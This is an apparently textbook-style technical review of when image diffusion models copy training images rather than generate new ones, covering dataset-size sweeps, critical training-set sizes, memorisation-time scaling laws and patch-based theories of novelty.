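Suppose there are as many examples as dimensions, nearly every direction has variance 1, and the noise variance is 0.01. Then $\kappa$ is about 0.105, about ten times the actual noise variance. In a direction with variance 1, the denoiser keeps 90% of the deviation instead of 99%, which makes little difference. In the few directions with variance 0.01, it keeps 9% instead of 50%. These low-variance directions carry the fine detail of an image, so a model trained on too little data pulls its samples towards a smooth average.

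Two models trained on separate data can share a bias. In the experiments with 64 × 64 faces, networks trained on up to 1,000 images largely reproduced them. Networks trained on 3,000 images no longer copied their training images, but the faces they generated had smoother textures and looked more like the average face. This shared error disappeared only at about 30,000 images. A dataset can be large enough to prevent copying but still too small for the model to generate faithful samples.

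The theory also predicts that, at each noise level, the variance is greatest in directions where $\lambda$ is about equal to $\kappa$, so two denoisers differ most in the overall shape of a face at high noise and in fine detail at low noise. For large $n$, the total variance falls in proportion to $1/n$, but in the generated images the differences in fine detail start to shrink only at larger dataset sizes. These predictions fit linear models closely. For convolutional networks trained on 30,000 faces, the predicted and actual differences for individual noise images had a rank correlation of only 0.33, and the actual differences were much larger than predicted.

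Pavlova and Wei found a related limit by starting from clean photographs with a little added noise instead of from pure noise. Their two models each trained on 100,000 faces. At a noise level of 1, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the models' scores pointed in nearly the same direction. At 0.001, their cosine similarity was only 0.55. The outputs still looked alike, but the difference may matter more for likelihood than for appearance, because the bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives errors at low noise the most weight. The original experiment could not have detected the difference, since its sampler stopped at a noise level of 0.05.

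### Removing one image, person or artist

Replacing the whole training set shows how much a model depends on its data overall. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) measure how much a generated image depends on any single part of the data. They generate an image, remove one unit of the training data, and generate again from the same noise. A unit can be one image, all the images of one person, or all the works of one artist. The *counterfactual radius* is the largest change in the image that removing any one unit can cause.

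Retraining a model for every unit would be too slow, so the method averages the outputs of several component models, each trained on part of the data. With 12 components, for example, each unit could be used to train a different set of six, which allows for up to 924 units. Removing a unit means switching off the six components trained on it. Because no two units share the same six, every other unit still has at least one working component that was trained on it.

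They trained 24 of these ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven datasets. The average radius fell roughly as a power of the dataset size, and the fit was better for pixel distances ($R^2=0.85$) than for distances between image features (0.59). The radius also fell when the units were people or artists. It still fell when they divided the handwritten digits into 96 units and increased the number of images in each, so the decline was not just a result of each unit becoming a smaller share of the data.

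Switching off half the components also weakens the influence of all the remaining data, so part of the measured change may not come from the missing unit. To check this, Dai and Gifford trained 1,280 separate models, each on a set of 256 or 1,024 digit images with one image left out. The radius was again smaller for the larger set. This supports the trend, but only for small sets of simple images.

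Their results also show that the training image closest to a sample may have had little influence on it. In a model trained on 50,000 artworks, the closest match to one generated picture was a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of his work from the training data left the picture largely unchanged. In a model trained on 1,336 artworks, removing the work of the painter of the closest match changed the result substantially.

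"Unattributable" usually means that removing any one unit changes the image only slightly. In an experiment that restricted pixels to black or white so that two images could match exactly, only 14 of 3,731 generated digits stayed identical whichever unit was removed. A small radius also does not rule out copying, because the radius, like van den Burg and Williams's leave-one-out score, can miss copies of duplicated photographs. This can happen when the duplicates belong to separate units. Training on separate data avoids this problem if all versions of a photograph go to the same model, because the other model then has no version to copy.

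## How much data does a model of a given size need to stop copying?

Researchers measure this with a *dataset-size sweep*, in which they train the same network on larger and larger subsets of one dataset and record the memorised fraction each time. The *critical training-set size* is the number of examples around which a model of a given size stops copying. It also depends on how researchers set up the sweep, so it is not a fixed property of the network.

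### Designing a sweep

The subsets can be nested, so that each one contains all the smaller ones, or independent. With nested subsets, only the added images differ from one size to the next, but an unusual image in the smallest subset affects every result. Independent subsets show how much the outcome depends on the particular images, but they become less independent as they approach the size of the full dataset. Two random subsets of 40,000 drawn from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images have about 32,000 in common.

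The training budget usually matters more. Gu and colleagues trained for 40,000 *epochs* (passes over the training set) at every dataset size, so the network trained on each image equally often. Larger datasets therefore got more training steps, about 390,000 for 5,000 images compared with 78,000 for 1,000. Fixing the number of steps instead gives each image in a larger dataset fewer repeats, which reduces copying by itself. When Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, they always stopped after 400,000 images, counting repeats. Each image was repeated 1,000 times in a set of 400, but only 200 times in a set of 2,000. With the same caption for every image, the memorised fraction fell from 22% to 0.06%, and we can't tell how much of the fall came from the extra images and how much from the fewer repeats.

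Training until copying stops increasing would avoid this problem, but it can take extremely long because copying starts later on larger datasets. Bonnaire et al., in *Why Diffusion Models Don’t Memorize* (2025), found that a model trained without limit avoids overfitting only when the dataset exceeds a critical size, which depends on the model. A sweep with limited training will tend to underestimate this critical size. According to George, Veiga and Macris, in *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features*, the number of noise patterns per training image also has a large effect on copying. Longer training normally increases that number too.

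### The first systematic sweeps

Yoon et al. and Gu et al. carried out the first systematic sweeps in 2023. Yoon et al. concluded that memorisation and generalisation are mutually exclusive. Their hypothesis, as Gu et al. summarise it, is that a diffusion model generalises when it fails to memorise, which happens when the dataset is large and the network comparatively narrow. A single model may also copy some classes and generalise on others.

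Gu and colleagues define *effective model memorisation* (EMM) as the largest dataset size at which the model still mostly behaves like the memorising optimum:

$$\text{EMM}=\max\{N:\ \mathbb{E}[\text{memorised fraction}]\ge 0.9\}.$$

They estimate EMM by training models at several dataset sizes and interpolating between the last size with at least 90% copies and the first with fewer. The 90% threshold is arbitrary, but their main comparisons came out the same way with other thresholds. Copying starts to decline around the EMM but continues at larger dataset sizes. Their basic CIFAR-10 model has an EMM of about 1,000, yet 9% of its samples are still copies when they train it on 5,000 images.

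| Training images | No labels | True class labels | A unique label for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 61% | 79% | 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 35% | 56% | 99.9% |
| 4,000 | 17% | 38% | 99.6% |
| 5,000 | 9% | 23% | 99.7% |

Interpolating in this table gives an EMM of about 1,070 without labels and 1,380 with true labels. With unique labels it is above 5,000.

Lower resolution makes images easier to copy. The EMM rose from about 1,000 at 32 × 32 pixels to just over 4,000 at 16 × 16 and about 8,000 at 8 × 8. Each halving of the width and height cut the number of values per image to a quarter. The first halving raised the EMM about fourfold, but the second only doubled it.

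Widening the network had a similarly large effect. Gu and colleagues increased the width setting from 128 to 320, which gave the network about six times as many parameters (219 million), and the EMM rose to about 5,000. Adding depth raised the EMM much less. It rose between two and six blocks of layers at each resolution, then fell. At 12 blocks the network had 138 million parameters, but its EMM was only between 1,000 and 2,000. Other design choices also matter. On the same 1,000 images, over 90% of one standard architecture's outputs were copies, compared with about 45% of another's. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to copying unless the rest of the design stays the same.

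Surprisingly, ten random labels increased copying about as much as the ten true ones, so the effect doesn't depend on the labels describing the images. With 5,000 training images, 1,000 random labels raised the memorised fraction from about 10% to over 90%. Gu and colleagues also gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images a unique label. Within 12,000 epochs, over 65% of the model's samples were copies, while the same model without labels produced none.

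Part of the explanation is that the memorising optimum averages only over images with the requested label, or about five images when 5,000 images share 1,000 labels. But the network still has to reproduce all 5,000 images with largely shared parameters, which is hard to reconcile with a capacity of only about 1,000 images. The layer that encodes the labels adds some parameters, but a simple storage limit is probably not the full explanation.

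### When copying gives the lower training loss

A model too small to store its whole training set can reduce its training loss either by storing part of the set or by learning the true distribution. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that training leads to whichever has the lower training loss.

They test this on data from $K$ equally likely Gaussian clusters, using a denoiser built from $M$ Gaussian components. With $K$ components, the denoiser can match the true distribution exactly. With one component of zero width on each of the $N$ training examples, it is the memorising optimum. They then compare two denoisers:

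- The *generalising denoiser* is the best one for the true distribution.
- The *partial copier* memorises $M$ of the training examples and ignores the rest.

Suppose the clusters are far apart and have standard deviation $s$ in each of $d$ dimensions. At noise level $\sigma$, the two training losses exceed the loss of the memorising optimum by approximately

$$\underbrace{\frac{d\,s^2\sigma^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}}_{\text{generalising}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{C\left(1-\frac{M}{N}\right)d\,s^2}_{\text{partial copier}},$$

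where $C$ is between 1 and 2. These are approximations for high dimensions and noise that is not too strong, converted here to noise levels. The generalising denoiser has a moderate error on every example, because it does not know which points in a cluster are in the training set. The partial copier is almost perfect on the examples it has stored, but it turns each of the others into the wrong example, so its loss falls as $M$ grows.

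For instance, take 200 training examples in 50 dimensions, with $s=\sigma=1$ and $C=2$. The generalising denoiser has an excess loss of 25. A partial copier that stores 100 examples has an excess loss of 50, one that stores 150 has 25, and one that stores 180 has 10. The crossover is at 150 components, and copying gives the lower loss in any larger model. At a single noise level, the general formula is

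$$M^*=N\left(1-\frac{\sigma^2}{C(s^2+\sigma^2)}\right).$$

Training covers many noise levels, so the actual prediction uses a weighted average over them, but $M^*$ remains proportional to $N$.

Buchanan and colleagues trained denoisers for many combinations of $N$, $d$ and $K$, and recorded the smallest $M$ at which at least half of the samples were copies. A single weighting of the noise levels reproduced the results, with $M^*=4N/5$. So a model with 80 components would mostly copy a training set of up to about 100 examples. They chose the weighting to fit the observed transitions, so the theory predicts that $M^*$ is proportional to $N$, but not the factor of 4/5. Still, the predictions were accurate to within one or two components on average, including for combinations left out of the fit.

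They also found an abrupt transition on synthetic images made by colouring pictures of clothing, but they did not test real photographs. *Provable Separations Between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Ye et al., 2026) proves a related result for neural networks. A network has to grow with the number of training examples to represent the memorising optimum, but it can represent the true score more compactly.

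### Model information

Pai and colleagues study the transition in real image models by asking how much a sample reveals about the training set behind it. Their measure, *model information*, is the mutual information between a trained model and one of its samples:

$$I=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\bar q)\right],$$

where $q$ is the distribution one model has learned, $\bar q$ is the average of the learned distributions over all possible training sets, and the expectation is over training sets. Suppose there are only two equally likely training sets, with no images in common. If both models copy, any sample identifies its training set, and $I$ is $\ln 2\approx0.69$. If both learn the same distribution, a sample reveals nothing and $I$ is zero.

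Mutual information is usually very hard to estimate for images, but here the denoisers provide it. Converted to noise levels, the formula is

$$I=\int\frac{1}{\sigma^3}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|D(x;\sigma)-\bar D(x;\sigma)\|^2\,d\sigma.$$

$\bar D$ is the best denoiser for $\bar q$. It averages the models' denoisers, giving more weight to models more likely to have produced $x$. For models that copy, the integral goes to infinity as the noise approaches zero, so Pai and colleagues stop the integral at a small positive noise level. Like the comparison of two separately trained models, model information measures variance, not bias.

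The researchers needed four models for each combination of network size and dataset size. They used two to approximate the average and compared the other two with it. On Fashion-MNIST, estimates from four models were on average only 7% higher than estimates from ten.

### From copies to blurred images to better ones

In their main sweep, Pai and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet photographs at 64 × 64 pixels. They used four network sizes, from 6.7 million to 83 million parameters, and 12 dataset sizes, from 10 to 100,000 images, and trained four models for each combination, or 192 in total. Every run lasted at least 10,000 steps, and runs on larger datasets lasted about 200 epochs, so images in smaller datasets were repeated more often. Each image in a set of 1,000 was used about 1,280 times.

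Model information was high and nearly constant for the smallest datasets. It then fell gradually as the dataset grew more than tenfold, and levelled off at a small value. It stayed above zero because random differences between training runs and errors in the estimate remain even when all models have the same data.

The researchers describe this curve by starting from a model that estimates only the covariance of Gaussian data in $d$ dimensions. With fewer than $d$ examples, the estimate has zero variance in some directions, and those directions change with the training set, so a sample reveals a lot about the training set. With many more than $d$ examples, model information falls as $d^2/4N$. In this simple model, the transition is sharp and occurs at $N=d$. For real networks, they assume that the data consist of many groups of dimensions, each with its own transition, and that the group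 sizes are spread around a typical value, which is their critical training-set size, $N_c$. The resulting scaling law has nine fitted parameters and fits all four datasets they tried better than two alternatives with generic curves.

| Parameters | Critical size $N_c$ | Half of samples are copies at | Local peak in FID at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 million | 350 | about 90 | 400 |
| 20 million | 511 | about 140 | 630 |
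| 44 million | 673 | about 170 | 1,000 |
| 83 million | 836 | about 180 | 1,000 |

About half of the samples were copies when the dataset was a quarter of the critical size, and copying had practically stopped just above the critical size. The researchers tested 1,024 samples for copying in each combination, so finding none would rule out rates above about 0.3%. The peaks in FID are approximate because they can only be located at one of the 12 dataset sizes tested.

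As the training set grew, FID improved (fell) while the models were still copying, because a larger set of copied images covers more of the true distribution. It rose to a local peak just after copying stopped, when the samples were new but blurred, and then fell again. For the biggest network on CIFAR-10, FID was 31 with 710 training images, when 61% of samples were copies, and 89 with 2,900, when only 0.1% were. It fell to 23 with 6,500 images and to 7.8 with all 50,000.

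Yoon and colleagues' dichotomy therefore needs qualifying, because a model that has stopped copying may still produce unfaithful samples, as Wang and colleagues also found for faces. This is a practical problem for small datasets. For the smallest of these networks, a training set of 500 photographs would be above the critical size of 350 but close to the peak in FID. The numbers would probably differ for medical scans.

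### Predicting a larger run

Pai and colleagues tested the scaling law by fitting it to the three smaller networks and predicting results for the largest one on 250,000 images, a dataset size outside the original sweep. The prediction for model information was 235 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), and the measured value was 221. They predicted no copies and found none. The predicted FID was 33.5 and the measured one 28.5, so the prediction was about 18% too high. (Their own figure, within 15%, is relative to the prediction.)

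The absence of copies was easy to predict, since 250,000 images is about 300 times the critical size. The transition is a better test. For the largest network, the predicted share of copies was 22% at 400 images and 3.3% at 630, and the measured shares were 17% and 2.7%. This is good accuracy for a network size that was not in the fit. The FID predictions are weaker evidence for model information, because a plain regression on dataset size and parameter count did almost as well.

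### Does the critical size grow in proportion to the model?

In Buchanan and colleagues' theory, a model with ten times as many components can copy ten times as many examples. Pai and colleagues find much slower growth in real networks. Their critical dataset size grows as the parameter count raised to the power 0.35 on ImageNet, and to powers between 0.31 and 0.49 across the four datasets, so ten times as many parameters would raise it only two- to threefold.

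The two results measure size differently. In the theory, one component can hold one complete training example, so proportional growth is natural. A neural network has no such unit, and Pai and colleagues made their networks wider and deeper together. On ImageNet, the critical dataset size was roughly proportional to width, at a little over five images per channel, while the parameter count grew roughly as the cube of the width. Gu and colleagues' results also suggest that the growth depends on how parameters are added. When they only widened the network, increasing the parameter count about sixfold raised the EMM more than fourfold, so the EMM grew roughly as the parameter count to the power of 0.8.

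A shortage of parameters does not seem to explain the slow growth. At its critical size, the smallest ImageNet network has about 1.6 parameters for every number in its training images, and the largest has about eight. If storage were the only limit, the largest network should have been able to copy a much bigger dataset.

Training length is another likely reason the results differ. On CIFAR-10, about 2,400 training images was the size at which half of the outputs from Gu and colleagues' basic model were copies, after 40,000 epochs. For a network of roughly similar size in Pai and colleagues' sweep, that size was about 700 images, after about 1,800 epochs. The studies also used different optimisers and batch sizes, so training length may not account for the whole difference. Still, a model with a critical size of a few hundred images may copy from a dataset of 1,000 if training continues for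 much longer.

### New images that keep recurring

Near the transition, some samples are neither copies nor ordinary new images. The researchers behind *Memorization to Generalization* trained diffusion models on 38 dataset sizes for each of four image datasets, from two images up to the full training set. From each model they generated four times as many samples as it had training images, and sorted the samples into three groups:

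- *Memorised* samples nearly match a training image.
- *Spurious* samples do not match any training image, but nearly match another generated sample.
- *Generalised* samples match neither.

As the training set grew, the share of memorised samples fell and the share of generalised samples rose. Spurious samples were most common at intermediate sizes. For example, the model repeatedly generated a shirt with a single sleeve, although the most similar training images showed shirts with two sleeves or none.

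The name "spurious" comes from research on *associative memories*, networks that store patterns and recall them from damaged versions of them. When such a network stores too many patterns, it starts to recall stable patterns that were not among them. These are often blends of stored patterns, but the researchers do not claim that spurious samples in diffusion models are blends. In a two-dimensional example with training points on a circle, the model reproduced the training points when there were two, produced some new stable points when there were nine, and filled in the whole circle when there were 1,000.

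They tested the stability of real samples by adding noise and checking whether the sampler returned to the same image. On average, the sampler recovered memorised samples from the most noise, spurious samples from less, and generalised samples from the least. The exact share of spurious samples depends on the chosen distance thresholds. It could also depend on how many samples they generate, since more samples give more chances of a match, but generating up to eight times as many samples as training images did not change the overall pattern.

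Spurious samples pass a nearest-neighbour test for copying, but they make a model's output less varied than one would expect from the memorised fraction. Researchers who search for copies by sampling repeatedly could also mistake spurious samples for copies, unless they compare the repeated images with the training set, as Carlini and colleagues did for Stable Diffusion.

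## When during training does copying begin?

A model may generate only new images early in training and mostly copies of its training images later. The *memorisation time* is the training step at which copying begins. Some researchers find it by counting copies among the model's samples, and others use the step at which held-out loss starts to rise or to separate from training loss. In experiments on images, text and artificial data, the memorisation time grows roughly in proportion to the number of training examples.

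### Good samples first, copies later

Bonnaire et al. trained networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 CelebA portraits, in greyscale at 32 × 32 pixels. Their main network had 4 million parameters and was trained in batches of up to 512 images. At 40 points in each run, they generated 10,000 samples, computed FID against held-out portraits, and counted copies using the nearest-neighbour ratio with a threshold of 1/3.

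FID reached its minimum after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Copying began after about 300 steps for every image in the training set. For $n$ images, the two times are therefore

$$\tau_{\text{gen}}\approx 100{,}000\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tau_{\text{mem}}\approx 300\,n .$$

With 1,024 training images, for example, the network produced no copies at step 190,000, when its FID was 35. By step 1.62 million, 47% of its samples were copies.

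With the figures above, copying starts at step 300,000 for 1,000 images, so it should start near step 9 million for 30,000 images, a dataset 30 times as large. The samples become good at about step 100,000 in both cases. With fewer than about 330 images, copying would begin before the samples were good. These numbers apply to one network and one optimiser. Bonnaire et al. also tested Adam, the optimiser most diffusion models use, on synthetic data and found the same pattern in far fewer steps.

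The held-out loss at a low noise level began to rise before copies appeared, and the delay between the two was consistent. Sule and colleagues saw no such rise on ImageNet, perhaps because they averaged the loss over noise levels.

### Three regimes of dataset size and model size

Bonnaire et al. also varied the network's width, from 0.26 million to 16 million parameters. Doubling the width roughly halved both the time until the network produced good samples and the time until it began copying. The smallest dataset that left a gap between the two times was about the same for every width except the narrowest.

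They divide the possible combinations of dataset size and parameter count into three regimes:

- With very few images, copying has already begun when the samples become good.
- With more images, the network is still able to copy, but it first goes through a period of producing good new samples. They call this *dynamical regularisation*.
- Above a dataset size that depends on the number of parameters, the network cannot represent the memorising optimum and does not copy however long it trains. They call this *architectural regularisation*.

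The boundary of the third regime is hard to locate, because a network that would never copy looks the same as one that would have started copying after training stopped. Bonnaire et al. estimated the boundary from runs of 2 million steps. Their main network starts copying after 300 steps per training image, so runs of that length can only show copying for training sets of up to about 6,700 images, and the true boundary may be higher.

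### Why more data delays copying

Bonnaire et al. derive the two times for a two-layer network simple enough to analyse exactly. The first layer consists of $p$ fixed random features, and training adjusts only the second. The training loss is then a quadratic function of the trained weights, and gradient descent reduces the error in each direction of weight space independently. After time $\tau$, the error in a direction with curvature $\lambda$ has shrunk by a factor of $e^{-\lambda\tau}$. If one direction has curvature 1 and another 0.001, then at $\tau=10$ the first error has almost vanished and the second is still 99% of its original size.

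When $p$ is much larger than $n$, and $n$ is much larger than the data dimension $d$, the curvatures that affect the loss fall into two separate groups. The large curvatures depend on the covariance of the true distribution and not on which examples are in the training set. Learning in the directions of large curvature lowers both training and held-out loss. The other curvatures are smaller by a factor of about $n/d$. Learning in their directions fits the individual examples, so training loss falls while held-out loss rises. With 100 examples per dimension, overfitting therefore takes roughly 100 times as long as generalising. The analysis covers one noise level at a time and tracks loss, so it does not predict when the first copies would appear.

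Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, obtain the same dependence from *kernel regression*, which predicts the value at one point from the values at other points, using a fixed measure of similarity. It also describes networks whose internal features hardly change during training. Their argument has three steps:

1. At a low noise level $\sigma$, the noisy training data form $n$ separate clouds, one around each example, and each cloud has $1/n$ of the total probability.
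2. The score of the memorising optimum is the true score plus a remainder. Inside each cloud, the main part of the remainder is a small field of arrows pointing at the training example in the centre, which they call a *scorelet*. A model has to learn the scorelets in order to copy.
3. Kernel regression learns a pattern more slowly when less of the data supports it. All the data support the true score, so the time needed to learn it does not depend on $n$. Each scorelet has the support of only one cloud.

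The result is a lower bound on the memorisation time,

$$\tau_{\text{mem}}\gtrsim\frac{n}{\sigma^{\nu}},$$

up to a constant. The exponent $\nu$ depends on how smooth the similarity measure is. It is 1 for a standard type of network (ReLU) and 2 for random features, so halving the noise level doubles or quadruples the bound. In simulations with one-hidden-layer networks, the memorisation time followed the formula closely, even when the features were free to change.

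### The same law in larger models and in text

Favero and colleagues trained networks of about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. Every network was copying by the end of training, with memorised fractions from 1% for the largest dataset to 100% for the smaller ones. The memorisation time was again nearly proportional to the dataset size. When they fitted this relationship using only datasets of up to 2,048 images, it predicted the memorisation time for 16,384 images to within 12% of the measured value. This is good evidence that the relationship holds for datasets at least eight times as large as the largest one used to fit it.

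They found the same proportionality when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on up to 8,192 captioned images, and in a text diffusion model with 165 million parameters. They trained the text model on sets of 64 to 1,024 Wikipedia passages, each 256 characters long. Late in training on the largest set, it reproduced whole passages with a few wrong letters.

They also repeated Kadkhodaie and colleagues' comparison at several points during training, using two models trained on separate sets of 2,048 faces. The models turned the same noise into nearly identical faces until copying began. After that, their outputs diverged, and each model's faces moved closer to its own training images.

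### When copying comes before generalisation

The time needed to produce good samples hardly depends on dataset size, but depends on how hard the data are to learn. Favero and colleagues showed this with strings from artificial grammars whose rules are nested in levels. For one grammar, a model needs about 4,096 training strings to learn all the rules. A model trained on 256 strings produced valid ones only by copying, while more than 85% of the strings from a model trained on 16,384 were valid before copying began. For a deeper grammar, which takes about 10,000 strings to learn, a model trained on 1,024 learned the lower-level rules but satisfied the deepest ones only once it was copying.

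Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, directly varied how hard the rule was to learn. Their images have 36 black or white pixels, divided into groups, and every group must contain an even number of black pixels. A diffusion model learned the rule in about 1,000 steps with groups of two, 10,000 with groups of three and 100,000 with groups of four. The memorisation time hardly depended on group size. It was about $35\,n^{1.14}$ steps for $n$ training images, although samples were already drifting towards the training set before then. By this formula, 30 times as much data makes the memorisation time about 48 times as long.

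With groups of six, models trained on 1,024 or 2,048 images copied before they learned the rule, while those trained on about 4,000 or more learned it. No model learned the rule for groups of nine or more within a million steps. Models trained on a small dataset may therefore never reach a point in training when their samples are both new and faithful. FID might not reveal this, because it does not measure whether samples obey such rules.

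### Marion and Wu's sweep on CIFAR-10

Marion and Wu varied four settings in one set of experiments:

- dataset size, from 2,048 to 16,384 images
- network size, from 3 million to 201 million parameters
- batch size, from 16 to 128 images
- learning rate, from 0.00001 to 0.0004

They defined the memorisation time as the training step at which held-out loss separates from training loss. They also counted samples whose SSCD similarity to a training image exceeded 0.6. They measured fidelity by the lowest *sliced Wasserstein distance* reached before the memorisation time. This distance compares two sets of image features along many one-dimensional projections.

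| Change | Steps before copying | Best fidelity before copying |
|---|---|---|
| More training images | More, in proportion | Better |
| Larger network | Fewer | Better |
| Larger batch | Fewer, in inverse proportion | Worse |
| Higher learning rate | More than inverse proportion predicts | Better |

Copying also spread more slowly on larger datasets once it had begun. More data and larger networks both improved the best images a model produced before it started copying, even though they change the ratio of parameters to examples in opposite directions. This makes the effect of network size hard to explain with any theory based only on that ratio.

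Marion and Wu's batch-size result conflicts with other experiments. In their sweep, doubling the batch halved the number of steps before copying, so the onset of copying depended on how many times the network had seen each image. Bonnaire et al. trained on 128 to 512 images with the whole dataset in every batch, so each image appeared once per step. By Marion and Wu's rule, copying should have started at the same step for every dataset size, but the memorisation time still grew in proportion to the dataset. Favero and colleagues also report that the memorisation time was essentially the same for small batches and full batches.

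The experiments used different networks, optimisers and ranges of batch size, so they do not settle the question. One possible explanation is that larger batches speed up learning only up to a point. Anyone extrapolating a memorisation time from a small dataset to a larger one should keep the batch size fixed.

### Distances to training and held-out images

Marion and Wu found that a model's FID against its training images was almost the same as its FID against held-out images throughout training, and the same was true of the sliced Wasserstein distance. They had expected a model that copies to have a lower FID against its training images. They explain the result with the triangle inequality. If the training and held-out sets are a distance of 2 apart, and the samples are 10 from the training set, then the samples must be between 8 and 12 from the held-out set. Two large random draws from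 the same source are close together, so we can learn little about copying from this comparison.

During training, both distances fell, rose while the training loss was still low, and then fell again. Copying might explain the second fall, since copies score well on both distances, but it does not explain the rise. Marion and Wu checked whether the model was learning different noise levels at different times and found no meaningful pattern. They did not see the effect in similar experiments on ImageNet, and its cause is unknown.

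Other studies found different patterns. In Favero and colleagues' run on 16,384 images, FID was lowest around the memorisation time and then rose. Bonnaire et al. describe FID as flat after its first minimum, though Marion and Wu point out a similar rise and fall in their results for 1,024 portraits. The lowest FID is therefore not a reliable sign that copying is about to begin.

### Can a high learning rate prevent copying?

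*Taking a Big Step* (Wu, Marion and colleagues, 2025) argues that training with a high learning rate cannot settle at the memorising optimum. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature $\lambda$, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$. With a learning rate of 0.1, a curvature of 5 halves the distance at each step. A curvature of 30 multiplies it by −2, so the weights overshoot to twice the distance on the other side. Training can settle only where $\lambda$ is at most $2/\eta$.

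The memorising optimum is very steep at low noise. In the example with training points at −1 and +1, the slope of the best guess halfway between the points is $1/\sigma^2$, which is 4 at a noise level of 0.5 and 100 at 0.1. Wu and colleagues prove that a network close to such a function has a sharply curved loss, so a high learning rate moves it away from that function. If the learning rate is above a threshold proportional to $\sigma^2$, the training loss at any stable minimum is higher than at the memorising optimum by at least a fixed amount. The theorem covers one-dimensional data, two-layer networks and a single low noise level.

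That amount may be tiny, however, because it shrinks in proportion to $\sigma^{20}$ under the suggested limit on the network's weights. The theorem shows that the network cannot match the optimum exactly, but it does not rule out a network close enough to produce near-copies.

Their experiments show a stronger effect. They trained a two-layer network on ten points from a two-dimensional Gaussian. Its samples gathered around the training points at a learning rate of 0.05, but followed a Gaussian fitted to those points at a rate of 2. Because the true distribution was Gaussian, the test could not show whether a high learning rate also prevents a model from learning more complicated structure.

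On CIFAR-10, Marion and Wu found that the learning rate had little effect once copying had begun, even though their highest rate was close to the point where training becomes unstable. A high rate did improve fidelity during training, but the theory only describes where training can end. A high learning rate probably helps, but the evidence that it prevents copying comes from very small networks.

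### Does the linear law explain why large models rarely copy?

Marion and Wu think the law, together with the limited length of training, largely resolves this question. The explanation is convincing for a typical image in a very large dataset. At 300 steps per image, a network trained on a billion images would need 300 billion steps before it began copying. Large models are also wider, so they begin copying sooner, but by Bonnaire et al.'s scaling a network ten times wider would still need 30 billion steps.

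The number of steps per image is much less certain than the proportionality. Bonnaire et al.'s figure equals about 150,000 passes over the data with batches of 512. In Wang, Finn and Liu's experiments, copying began after about 10,000 passes. When Favero and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 8,192 images, their early-stopping checkpoint came after only about 16 passes, perhaps because the model had already learned so much about images. The largest set of photographs in any of these experiments had 32,768 images, so applying the law to billions is a long extrapolation. Marion and Wu acknowledge that some of their findings may not hold at larger scales.

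Limited capacity could also be part of the explanation, because a run that stops early cannot show whether time or capacity was the limit.

The law offers the least assurance against copying when images are duplicated. Carlini and colleagues extracted some of the most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set, even though that set is very large. Favero and colleagues' kernel argument suggests why a single memorisation time does not apply to such images. An image that appears 1,000 times has 1,000 times the probability of an image that appears once, so the model should learn its scorelet about 1,000 times sooner.

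Even without duplicates, some examples are copied earlier than others. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports the first training step at which each example from an artificial grammar appeared among a model's samples. On average, the more probable an example was under the true distribution, the earlier it appeared. The models also reproduced low-level features of the training data before they reproduced complete examples.

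## Why do real models produce anything new?

Limited size and training time keep a network from reaching the memorising optimum. Whether it then generates plausible new photographs or noise depends on what it learns instead.

### Different networks make the same errors

*Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg et al., 2024) compares four networks trained on CIFAR-10, including two transformers, with the memorising optimum. All four were close to the optimum at very low and very high noise, but far from it between noise levels of about 0.3 and 10. Around level 3, their predictions differed from the optimum's but resembled each other. Random training failures would not produce such similar errors in such different networks.

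Bertrand and colleagues found that these middle noise levels also determine whether a flow matching model produces new images. They built a hybrid sampler that follows the exact optimal velocity up to time $\tau$ and a trained network after that. With $\tau$ up to 0.2, the images were as far from the training set as those from the network alone. With $\tau=0.4$, they were almost the same as the copies of training images that the optimal velocity produces alone. In diffusion terms, those times correspond to noise levels of 4 and 1.5, so whatever makes the images new happens mostly between those levels.

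Niedoba and colleagues also measured how much each input pixel affects a given output pixel. At noise level 0.03, a patch of 3 × 3 pixels accounts for half of the total effect. At level 30, the patch must be 13 × 13 pixels, which is still less than a fifth of the image. Nearby pixels have no such extra influence in the memorising optimum, because its weights depend on the distance between whole images.

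### Recombining training patches

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) derives the best denoiser that satisfies two restrictions. *Locality* means the output at each pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it. *Translation equivariance* means shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. Convolutional networks roughly satisfy both because they slide the same small filters across the image.

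With locality alone, the derivation is the same as for the memorising optimum, except that it compares patches. If $x_{P(k)}$ is the patch around pixel $k$ of the noisy image, the best guess for that pixel is

$$D_k(x;\sigma)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i^{(k)}\,y_{i,k},\qquad w_i^{(k)}\propto\exp\left(-\frac{\|x_{P(k)}-y_{i,P(k)}\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Each pixel now has its own set of weights, so distant parts of the image can end up matching different training images. Adding equivariance extends the sum to patches from every position in every training image.

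Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. A one-dimensional version shows the steps. Take a strip of six pixels with its ends joined, code black as −1 and white as +1, and use patches of three pixels. The guess for a pixel is then $\tanh$ of its patch's sum divided by $\sigma^2$. At noise level 0.5, one noisy strip gives these guesses:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
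|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy value | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Local guess | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.99 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.96 |
| Memorising optimum | −0.66 | −0.66 | −0.66 | −0.66 | −0.66 | −0.66 |

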